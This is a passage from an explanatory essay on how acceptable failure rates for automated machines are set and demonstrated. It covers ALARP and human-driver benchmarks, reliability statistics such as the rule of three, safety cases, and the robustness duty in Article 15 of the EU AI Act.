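An earlier safety assessment of the same system let the network miss 19% of images and required only five detections out of 12. By Pai's formula, that design would miss about four signs in 10,000, twice the allowance. Engineers can find and correct a mistake like this themselves, but they can't calculate whether one failure in 1,000 flight hours is the right allowance for a minor hazard. Calling the hazard minor is also a judgement about how pilots behave. If pilots come to rely on the warning and stop looking for signs, a missed sign becomes more dangerous, and the derivation needs to start from a stricter allowance.

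### Three principles, different verdicts

Aviation regulators set acceptable failure rates in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that, under American guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once per billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

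Between those limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

A third approach compares the machine with whatever it replaces, usually a human driver in the case of vehicles. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448, a standard on hazards caused by a vehicle's limited abilities rather than broken parts, accepts several of these principles as a basis for a safety criterion. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two such comparisons. A "positive risk balance" means a lower risk of injury and death than with a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. The French principle GAMAB, "globally at least as good", uses existing systems as its benchmark.

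A hypothetical case shows how much the principles can differ. A company wants to use driverless forklifts that would seriously injure five people in every 10 million hours of operation. A second laser scanner, costing £2,000 per truck, would reduce this to 2.5. Over the same number of hours, average human drivers seriously injure eight people and careful ones injure two. The fixed limit for such machines is ten serious injuries.

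To apply ALARP, the company compares the scanner's cost with the value of the injuries it prevents. Each truck works for 20,000 hours, so fitting the scanner to 200 trucks prevents one injury, at a cost of £400,000. If the company values an avoided injury at £200,000 and regards a cost of up to three times the benefit as reasonable, it has to buy the scanner.

| Principle | Limit, in injuries per 10 million hours | Truck as designed (5) | Truck with second scanner (2.5) |
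|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10 | Accept | Accept |
| ALARP | Depends on the cost of improvement | Reject | Accept |
| As good as an average driver | 8 | Accept | Accept |
| As good as a careful driver | 2 | Reject | Reject |

All four rows use the same engineering data. The verdicts would change again if somebody set the fixed limit at four. They would also change if somebody decided that costs above the plain benefit were unreasonable, because the truck would then pass ALARP without the scanner.

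The last row is awkward because if the company may not use the improved truck, it will presumably keep its human drivers, who on average injure more than three times as many people. The British government uses a similar argument against setting a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver, because this would delay vehicles that could already reduce injuries. However, a worker may reasonably expect more of a machine that never gets tired than of a human colleague.

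People in Britain have disagreed about which human driver self-driving vehicles should be compared with. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, offered three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and the average driver, whom the vehicle would have to beat. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful driver, 56% of respondents agreed and 39% did not. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 now requires at least that level of safety, and the draft principles of 2026 adopt it as the standard. According to BIBA (2026), an insurance brokers' association, the consultation on the draft ran until 9 September and the final principles are due to go before Parliament in 2027.

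The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. British fleets will be too small for some years to give statistically significant results. Some police forces' collision records have been unreliable, and collisions can only be counted once a vehicle is on the road. The draft instead describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, which seems closer to how people think about driving. In six public workshops, participants tended to describe a careful and competent driver by what the driver does, not by accident rates. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority describes such a driver more concretely, as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

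Even with good accident data, a city must still decide how safe driverless cars should be. *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports an IIHS finding that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. That might satisfy a city that wants vehicles to beat the average driver. To require them to match a sober, attentive driver, the city would first need to know how often such drivers crash, and ordinary accident statistics also include drunk and distracted drivers.

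### An authority sets the number and engineers measure

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose separating the value judgement from the measurement. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input changes, ε, over which that limit applies. Then the developer estimates the system's failure rate statistically. The system is certified only if an upper bound on that rate is no higher than δ.

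They argue that nobody can derive δ from the system's behaviour or its training data, and that the developer should not choose it. They compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will accept for the sake of mobility. They want regulators and developers to work together on ε, since developers know more about the inputs a system will meet. They point out that the major regulatory frameworks for AI do not define acceptable risk numerically. The EU AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of robustness.

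This separation makes it clearer whom to hold responsible. If δ is public, an injured person can ask whether the limit was too lax or the product failed to meet it, and those are complaints against different people. At present, a developer can hide the same decision in a detection threshold that nobody outside the company sees.

The second stage is weaker. The developer takes images that the model classifies correctly, alters each one at random within ε, and estimates how often the alteration leads to a wrong answer. The method averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. Because the method uses only images that the model classifies correctly, a detector that misses a quarter of all people could still pass if its correct answers were stable. The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside ε.

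Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car's automatic emergency brake, dividing the permitted risk among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure used in aviation, and report no measurements from a real brake. They also say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, that is more than 2 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take over 70,000 years to test at a million images a second. Other statistical methods need fewer images, but an authority that chooses δ without asking engineers what they can measure may still set a rule that no product can satisfy, a problem the British government avoided by setting no number.

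Levy and Perl call for public deliberation but don't otherwise say how the authority should reach its decision. Their example suggests that, in practice, someone might borrow a respected number from another industry.

### Setting thresholds without a regulator

Companies already set thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, has the manufacturer define the acceptance criteria for its own system. Under guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, the manufacturer may use any metric, including deaths, injuries, collisions or the energy of impact, if it can show that safety does not fall compared with similar services. The choice of metric can matter a lot, because a slow shuttle that often hits bollards would do well on deaths but badly on collisions.

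An approval authority checks the manufacturer's criteria, so the manufacturer does not decide alone. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) still objected to the draft regulation. It wanted regulators to set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers to demonstrate that they meet them. It also asked for criteria stricter than current accident rates, and for regular reviews to tighten those criteria.

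International rules leave companies some of the same freedom, because a regulator can announce a standard and let the company decide most of its content. UN News (2026) reports that new UN regulations require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. In May 2026, Britain proposed an addition to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) that would have the manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the concept of a competent human driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) had already identified the acceptance criteria in an older UN regulation, and in the European one, as a minor weakness. Both use human performance as a baseline, but the UN text does not tie it to the conditions in which the system operates.

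Insurers can set a rough limit on risk by refusing cover or raising premiums, and they have good data. The British consultation cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. But premiums reflect what insurers expect to pay, which excludes injuries that never lead to a claim. Some respondents to the government's earlier call for evidence wanted insurers to be guided instead by official principles that would define acceptable risk.

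Professional bodies have a better case. The team behind the robot-arm camera took its limit from an industrial standard. Pai's work has informed committees of two aviation standards bodies, whose members include regulators. Levy and Perl say the one-in-a-billion figure came from decades of expert deliberation, so engineers contributed a good deal to their model of a public decision. A regulator may adopt such a number without changing it, but competitors then have to meet it too, and people outside the profession have somebody to complain to.

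Engineers' numbers are therefore often good, and regulators should take them into account. But they may not reflect what the people exposed to the risk would accept. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on safety arguments for automated vehicles, says that acceptance criteria should follow the expectations of stakeholders, and a committee of manufacturers represents those expectations poorly. In a warehouse, the company could agree on a limit with a trade union, whose members walk in front of the trucks every day, without involving the state. A carmaker has no comparable body to negotiate with, because pedestrians have no union and most of them will never know which cars they have walked past.

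## Can robustness be demonstrated before a system is used?

Builders have to show that their system stays below a chosen failure rate, preferably before it can hurt anyone. The most direct method is to run the system and count its failures. This works for modest targets, but it would take hundreds of thousands of years to demonstrate the rates required in aviation. Builders therefore also rely on simulation, records of how they developed the system and written arguments, all of which leave some doubt.

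### The rule of three

Suppose the forklift's detector has the same unknown probability p of missing each person it meets, and the encounters are independent. The probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, engineers can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which the run had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

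p ≈ 3/n

If the detector detects every person in 3,000 encounters, the engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one person in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to hours of operation.

| Target: at most one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
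| 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The top row is the target that Kurzidem and colleagues set for their robot-arm camera, and a large manufacturer could test it. The bottom row is the aviation figure for catastrophic failures. An annex to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, also specifies 3 billion hours at the standard's most demanding level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's figures, which rise to 4.6 billion hours for 99% confidence.

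Good systems often fail this test. A system that averages one failure per billion hours has a 5% chance of running for 3 billion hours without a failure. A system ten times better has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in that time. If one failure occurs, the engineers need about 4.7 billion hours in total to support the same claim.

### Two papers from 1993

Aviation has reason to set such a strict target. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), note that even at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Their concern was that nobody could show in advance that complex software met the target. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, independently reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying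 the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and looked at several possible shortcuts.

One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for a flight computer after 23 fixes. But the remaining bugs would appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new bug, possibly a worse one.

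Another shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the computer take a majority vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli consider a case in which joint failures actually occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal none, and the engineers would believe the system about 300 times safer than it is. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. The forklift's camera and lidar can also fail together, because dust can blind both at once.

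Littlewood and Strigini put the limit in terms of what a reasonable observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it this chance of surviving another t hours:

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Testing alone cannot justify much more confidence than this. To be confident of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, an observer must have been nearly as confident before the test, and that earlier confidence needs its own evidence.

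Neither paper rules out extremely reliable software, but a team could write it and have no way of knowing that it had. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the argument still held. They denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the testing budget. Meanwhile, the targets had become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while that of a newer British design needed 10⁻⁹.

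### What fleets have made measurable

The best-known version of this calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this. To show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it, the fleet would need 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

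Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that Kalra and Paddock mention neither of the 1993 papers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes a more substantial criticism, objecting to the use of the normal distribution when crashes are few. This makes little difference to the 11 billion miles, because the fleet would have about 99 fatal accidents over that distance. It matters more for a car that is far safer than human drivers. For an 80% improvement, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles, which cannot be right, since even a car with no fatal accidents would need 275 million. An exact calculation gives roughly 580 million. A very large improvement therefore takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a small one, but more than the formula suggests.

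Fleets have since reached this scale. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By the company's figures, its cars were in about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% rarer. The company publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation. It does not yet report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's estimate that even a fleet with a flawless record would need 275 million miles.

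The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. More importantly, Waymo could only collect this evidence by putting cars on the road. Kalra and Paddock asked whether anybody could demonstrate safety before the public was exposed, and for deaths the answer is still no.

### When the software or the surroundings change

Past evidence applies fully only to the same software in the same conditions. Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software restarts the count of operating hours unless somebody can justify keeping the old hours. They also reject the statistical approach more generally. One of their examples is a program whose counter overflows, so it works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another cannot handle 29 February, so if it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs perfectly for 35,040 hours and then fails.

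Defenders of the statistics reply that nobody knows in advance when the fatal input will arrive, so the failure looks random to an observer. This is reasonable if the test includes all the conditions of use in the right proportions, but the leap-year test left one out. The examples show that a clean record may be weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests, which further weakens the case for demonstrating robustness by testing. They also cast doubt on the last column of the table above, because a thousand trucks running for 13 days provide 300,000 hours, none of which involves a lens with five years of wear.

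Learned components make the problem worse because retraining can change a model's output for any image, whereas an engineer can sometimes show that a change to ordinary software affects only one module. The National Academies also argue that a system in an open world, where new kinds of vehicle or clothing keep appearing, needs continual data collection and retraining. If 1,000 forklifts each work 4,000 hours a year and the manufacturer retrains the detector every month, each version accumulates about 333,000 hours, which can support a claim of at most one failure in 110,000 hours. More frequent retraining keeps the detector up to date but leaves less evidence about each version. With weekly retraining, the figure drops to one failure in 26,000 hours.

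In practice, companies combine evidence from different versions. Waymo does this for most of its comparisons because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each, and it notes that researchers have treated older safety features the same way. The combined data show how well the company's cars have done over time, but they give weaker support to the latest release, which could contain a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini accept that small changes to a trusted design preserve some confidence, but only if its parts interact in simple ways that the engineers understand.

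Changes in a system's environment cause similar difficulties. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a modest change in operating conditions from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software. A forklift with a perfect record in dry warehouses may likewise do badly in a cold store.

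### Simulation and fault-free programs

Simulation can supply the missing hours. If 10,000 computers each simulate 100 hours of operation in an hour, they simulate 3 billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had changed what was feasible. But the simulator may be wrong, and so may the "test oracle", the program or person that decides whether each answer was right. If engineers are only 99% confident that the simulator reproduces everything that matters, more simulated hours cannot make them more than 99% confident in the result.

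Simulation can still provide useful evidence. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with their software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the study included only crashes that humans had caused, and a machine may crash in situations that people handle easily.

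Another response uses conservative Bayesian reasoning, which starts from confidence that a program has no dangerous faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of surviving n uses as

P(no failure in n uses) = P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ

P₀ is the probability that the program has no fault that could cause the failure in question, and q is the chance of failure per use if it has one. The result never falls below P₀, however large n is. Nobody knows q, so the method assumes the value that gives the worst prediction.

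Suppose certifiers are 90% confident that a program is free of such faults, and it then completes r flights without failure. Writing x for (1 − q)ʳ, its chance of completing another r flights is

(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

The lowest possible value is about 0.97, when x is 0.49, which corresponds to a fault just rare enough to have escaped notice so far. An observer with no prior opinion would have said 0.5. After those flights the certifiers have twice as much experience, so they can allow as many flights again. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping. An aircraft type might make hundreds of millions of flights, but perhaps only 1,000 test flights before certification. The certifiers need enough confidence for the small fleet that flies in the first six months, and can then use its record to judge the next six.

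Rushby and colleagues present this as an explanation of why certification works in aviation, and propose testing it by asking certifiers whether it matches their beliefs. The method is less helpful for a person detector, because engineers know it makes mistakes. If P₀ is 1%, the worst-case chance of completing another r uses falls from 97% to 18%. The method suits the simple program that brakes for any object the lidar detects, since engineers could plausibly believe that the program has no dangerous faults. Engineers who want evidence before deployment therefore have a reason to put the safety-critical decision in such a program.

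The 90% must itself be justified, usually by evidence from the development process, such as reviews that check the requirements and trace each one to the code. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how far a good track record can support this kind of belief. If a method has produced n successful systems and no failures, someone with no prior opinion should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and it takes 98 to reach 99%. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted way to measure similarity.

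### Building a safety case

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, developers often combine several in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building a safety case for a learned component. The method has six stages, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem. The forklift examples in the table are illustrative.

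| Stage | What the developers do | For the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out what the safety of the whole machine requires of the learned component | Find people early enough for the truck to stop, allowing for its brakes and lidar |
| 2. Requirements | Turn this into properties they can measure on a model | Miss at most one person in 1,000 encounters |
| 3. Data | State what the data must contain, then collect and check three separate sets | Include dust, crouching workers and reflective vests at night |
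| 4. Learning | Train a model on one set and test it on another | Compare several detectors and choose one |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on the third set, which has had no influence on training, or prove properties of it | Use images from warehouses that are absent from the other sets |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the machine and test the whole | Drive the truck towards dummies in poor light |

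At the end of each stage, the developers write down the part of the argument that it supports, together with its assumptions. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the early stages with a car that must locate people at a crossing from 50 metres away. A fragment of a safety case for such a detector might look like this:

- **Claim:** From 50 metres, the detector locates everyone on or near the crossing accurately enough for the car to respond safely.
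- **Assumption:** Fifty metres is far enough. The safety case for the whole car has to justify this.
- **Requirement on position:** Each box that the detector draws is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits around the person.
- **Requirement on misses:** The detector misses at most one person in 1,000.
- **Evidence:** It found everybody in 3,000 separate encounters in the verification data.

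The 10% rule comes from Hawkins and colleagues, but the evidence and the requirement on misses are added here for illustration. A detector that never drew a box would satisfy the 10% rule, so the case also needs the requirement on misses. A critic can ask whether the 3,000 encounters included wheelchair users, and whether anybody adjusted the model after seeing the results. Such questions are much harder to ask about a statement that says only that the detector is 99.9% accurate.

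Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied the whole method to a pedestrian braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They chose a minimal operational design domain but still produced a large safety case, built on 34 pieces of evidence and documentation. They found that simulated images were particularly limited as examples of things that are not pedestrians, and that the whole team had to agree on the score for choosing between trained models because it contained important trade-offs. Such a score might determine how many unnecessary stops to accept in order to miss one fewer pedestrian.

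A safety case organises existing evidence but adds none. It relies on experts or regulations to set the acceptable level of risk. Doubts about its assumptions also accumulate. If an argument needs ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them hold is about 60%.

### Judging what the evidence leaves open

A common argument for regulation starts here. Since the evidence runs out before the target, it says, someone with authority must judge the remainder.

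Testing can provide enough evidence for some systems. A manufacturer with 1,000 test machines can demonstrate a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours if the test conditions are realistic. Engineers can also change the design so that they have less to prove. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant also needed separate protection. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing systems with few interacting components so that analysis stays manageable. A company can also decide not to use the machine, or to put it behind a fence.

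Some machines, such as a driverless car in its first year, can provide their benefits only if people accept a risk that nobody can measure yet. Somebody has to decide whether to use them, and a company that launches one has already decided. But "authority" can mean either expertise or the right to decide for other people. Experts can weigh incomplete evidence better than most people, but they have no more hours of testing to go on than anybody else. Littlewood and Strigini say that early deployment on limited evidence is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that engineers should not overstate the evidence to hide this. If they are right, that is a reason to give the decision to somebody accountable to the people at risk, though not necessarily to a regulator.

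A system can also be approved for limited use. Suppose tests have shown, with 95% confidence, that a truck causes at most one injury per 100,000 hours. If 50 trucks work 1,000 hours each, they should then cause at most 0.5 injuries on average, while 5,000 trucks could cause 50. Limiting the fleet's size therefore limits the harm if the trucks are less safe than optimists expect. Kalra and Paddock recommend rules that work this way, with pilot schemes to produce evidence, scheduled reviews and requirements that change as evidence accumulates. Someone has to be able to stop the expansion when the results are bad, which is hard for a company that has already promised investors it will expand.

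### Independent judges and confirmation bias

A developer has reasons to judge its own product favorably, but it also knows the product best. Waymo uses its own guidelines to decide whether each software release is ready, and later uses its crash data to check that process. An outside assessor might take months to learn as much about a product as its developer knows, and may depend on the developer for information or fees. A separate team within the company could catch many technical errors, such as assuming that a detector's mistakes in successive images are independent.

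Formal independence does not guarantee that assessors will notice different things. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made mistakes that coincided. Two safety engineers with the same training may both forget about cold stores. An assessor who has investigated warehouse accidents might add more than a second expert in neural networks. However, the developer should not make the final decision about how much risk other people should bear, because its familiarity with the product cannot make up for its conflict of interest.

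Independence also matters because safety cases are criticised for inviting confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The people who write one start from the claim that a system is safe and collect support for it. Even an honest engineer working to a deadline will look for evidence to fill a gap in the case, and may not look for a test that would contradict it. Borg and colleagues set out to demonstrate a complete safety case, and the same team built both the system and the case. That is reasonable for a research demonstration but would be a poor arrangement for a car on sale.

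The criticism applies less to a case that states its assumptions openly, because critics then know which assumptions to challenge. AMLAS requires this, and its separate verification data can expose a model that performs well only on its developers' tests. But the developers usually choose the verification data too. A company could instead ask another team to show that the forklift is unsafe, let that team choose the warehouses and clothing used in its tests, and agree beforehand which results would stop the launch.

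## What does the EU AI Act require under the name of robustness?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes robustness a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which their makers must assess before selling them in the EU. But the Act gives no figure for how robust a system must be, and the standards meant to supply the details are late. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duty and moved machinery, including the forklift, under separate rules, which the European Commission has until August 2028 to put in place.

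A system can be high-risk because of its use. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists examples including scoring exams, sorting CVs and keeping critical infrastructure safe. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under existing European product law and needs a third party's assessment.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

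The duty is in Article 15, and the full text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Under paragraph 1, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, since no agreed ones existed. Under paragraph 3, providers, the companies that put systems on the market, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used.

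Paragraph 4, on robustness, says that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly those that come from contact with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, and the paragraph suggests redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds the example of a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its own operation. A simple program that brakes the forklift for any object its lidar detects would fit this description well.

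The rest of paragraph 4 concerns systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Suppose the forklift's detector retrains itself on images it has labelled. If it misses a crouching worker, it labels the image as an empty aisle, and the next version is more likely to make the same mistake. Providers must eliminate the risk of such feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible.

Paragraph 5 requires systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures against manipulated training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

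### How other articles set the level

The meaning of "appropriate" depends largely on other parts of the Act. Article 8 refers to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so the required level of robustness should rise as methods improve. Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life and allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. The provider initially decides what is acceptable.

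Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. Only 27 (31%) directly address risks specific to AI, while 40 concern processes and 20 concern documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9 concern processes, so a provider has to look for risks but gets no list of them. Article 15 names several kinds of attack but leaves accuracy and robustness abstract, and none of the 27 requirements explicitly mentions distribution shift. The 31% is approximate because four AI specialists from one institution sorted the requirements, and they agreed least about which ones were specific to AI.

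Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system, intervene and stop it, and who are aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight can make up for some lack of robustness, but only if the person has time to act. A forklift driver who trusts the detector may not be looking when it misses someone, and the truck needs two seconds to stop even when a computer issues the brake command.

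Article 43 covers conformity assessment, the procedure for showing before sale that a product meets the law. For medical devices and similar products, Article 15 becomes part of the assessment that product law already requires. Adding AI to a product does not automatically oblige the manufacturer to use an outside assessor. Where product law lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead, they may still do so. No outsider then has to examine the detector before sale, and its robustness depends heavily on what the standards contain.

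### Accidents, attacks and undefined words

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares Article 15 with the research literature and concludes that the Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine-learning researchers do. In the Act, robustness concerns accidental disturbances, such as a dusty lens on the forklift, and cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, such as a jacket printed with a pattern to fool the detector.

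The distinction between robustness and cybersecurity dates from the Commission's first draft of the Act. Earlier ethics guidelines had treated resistance to attack as part of technical robustness, and one of the Act's explanatory passages still does. The EU's Cybersecurity Act also blurs the distinction because its definition of cybersecurity includes accidental harm, and a certificate under that law can count as compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

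The distinction matters because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the duty is stronger for accidents because providers have more control over accidental causes. This explanation isn't entirely convincing, since a forklift's maker has no more control over dust or workers' winter coats at a customer's site than over a vandal.

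They also conclude that the stricter phrase "as resilient as possible" spells out what the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1 means for robustness. Taken literally, it would require a second laser scanner on every truck at any price. Articles 8 and 9 soften this by taking into account the state of the art, an acceptable remaining risk, and a balance between requirements. The result resembles the British ALARP principle, but without its test for when a safety measure costs too much.

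A second mismatch is that the Act regulates whole systems, whereas most robustness research studies models. A model's good leaderboard score is weak evidence that a truck with a camera, a brake and a driver will be robust. Nolte and colleagues interpret the Act as requiring providers to assess each component separately and then combine the results. This works badly when components fail together, for example because dust covers both the camera and the lidar, so someone still has to test the whole truck.

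The Act also does not define "consistent". Researchers often measure consistency by the variance of a score over time, with low variance meaning steady performance. By this measure, a detector that performs equally badly every month is perfectly consistent, while improving from 90% to 99% over a year makes a detector inconsistent. "Lifecycle" is unclear too. It could cover everything from initial design to disposal, or it could mean the same as "lifetime", which appears elsewhere in the Act and may refer only to the years in operation.

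The Act also does not settle how to measure robustness. Researchers usually compare a model's score in normal and disturbed conditions, so the choice of score can change the result. Suppose 1% of the images from a forklift's camera contain a person, and the detector never raises a false alarm. It misses 1% of these people in good light and 20% in poor light. Its accuracy over all images falls only from 99.99% to 99.8%, which looks very robust, but the share of people it finds falls from 99% to 80%. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the most flattering metric.

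Their analysis interprets the legal text, and they say they have no evidence yet of how the rules work in practice. Courts may read some of these phrases differently.

### Standards that depend on context

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, trace the lack of metrics and thresholds to the Act's breadth. The same article applies to software that marks exams and software that reads scans, so it can hardly specify a test. Building on Freiesleben and Grote's definition, they argue that which disturbances matter depends on the system's use, its data and the type of model.

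They illustrate this with two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One team tested a network for kidney cancer against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a network for tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both measured how well the network separated positive from negative cases before and after the disturbance, but the tests have almost nothing else in common. The comparison shows how much testing can vary, but not that the two networks need different tests, because a hospital would presumably want both to cope with new patients and new scanners.

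Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers of standards. General standards would set shared principles and terms. Standards for each field would list the likely disturbances, with their causes and possible remedies. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of current methods and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods and share their experience. This would leave providers less room for arbitrary choices, and it should stay up to date longer than a fixed document. But providers would be suggesting tests for their own products, and standards for each field would take time when even the general ones are behind schedule. The proposal also leaves open who should decide how large a drop in performance is tolerable.

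### Which standards exist

A harmonised standard is supposed to turn the Act's general duties into something engineers can follow. The European Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write it. Their national members comment on a draft at the enquiry stage and normally vote on the final text. The Commission then checks the published standard against the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. If it accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the system complies with the requirements the standard covers. Providers may use other methods, but they then have to show compliance without this presumption.

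Work on the standards has taken much longer than planned. A presentation from the Council of the European Union lists a first deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on delayed standards when the enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry will then not be addressed until the next version. The first editions may therefore contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

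The first standard written for the Act came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard on quality management, or how a provider organises and checks its work. It has given a presumption of conformity since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. Drafts of three more standards reached the enquiry in May, covering risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)), cybersecurity (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*) and logging (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*).

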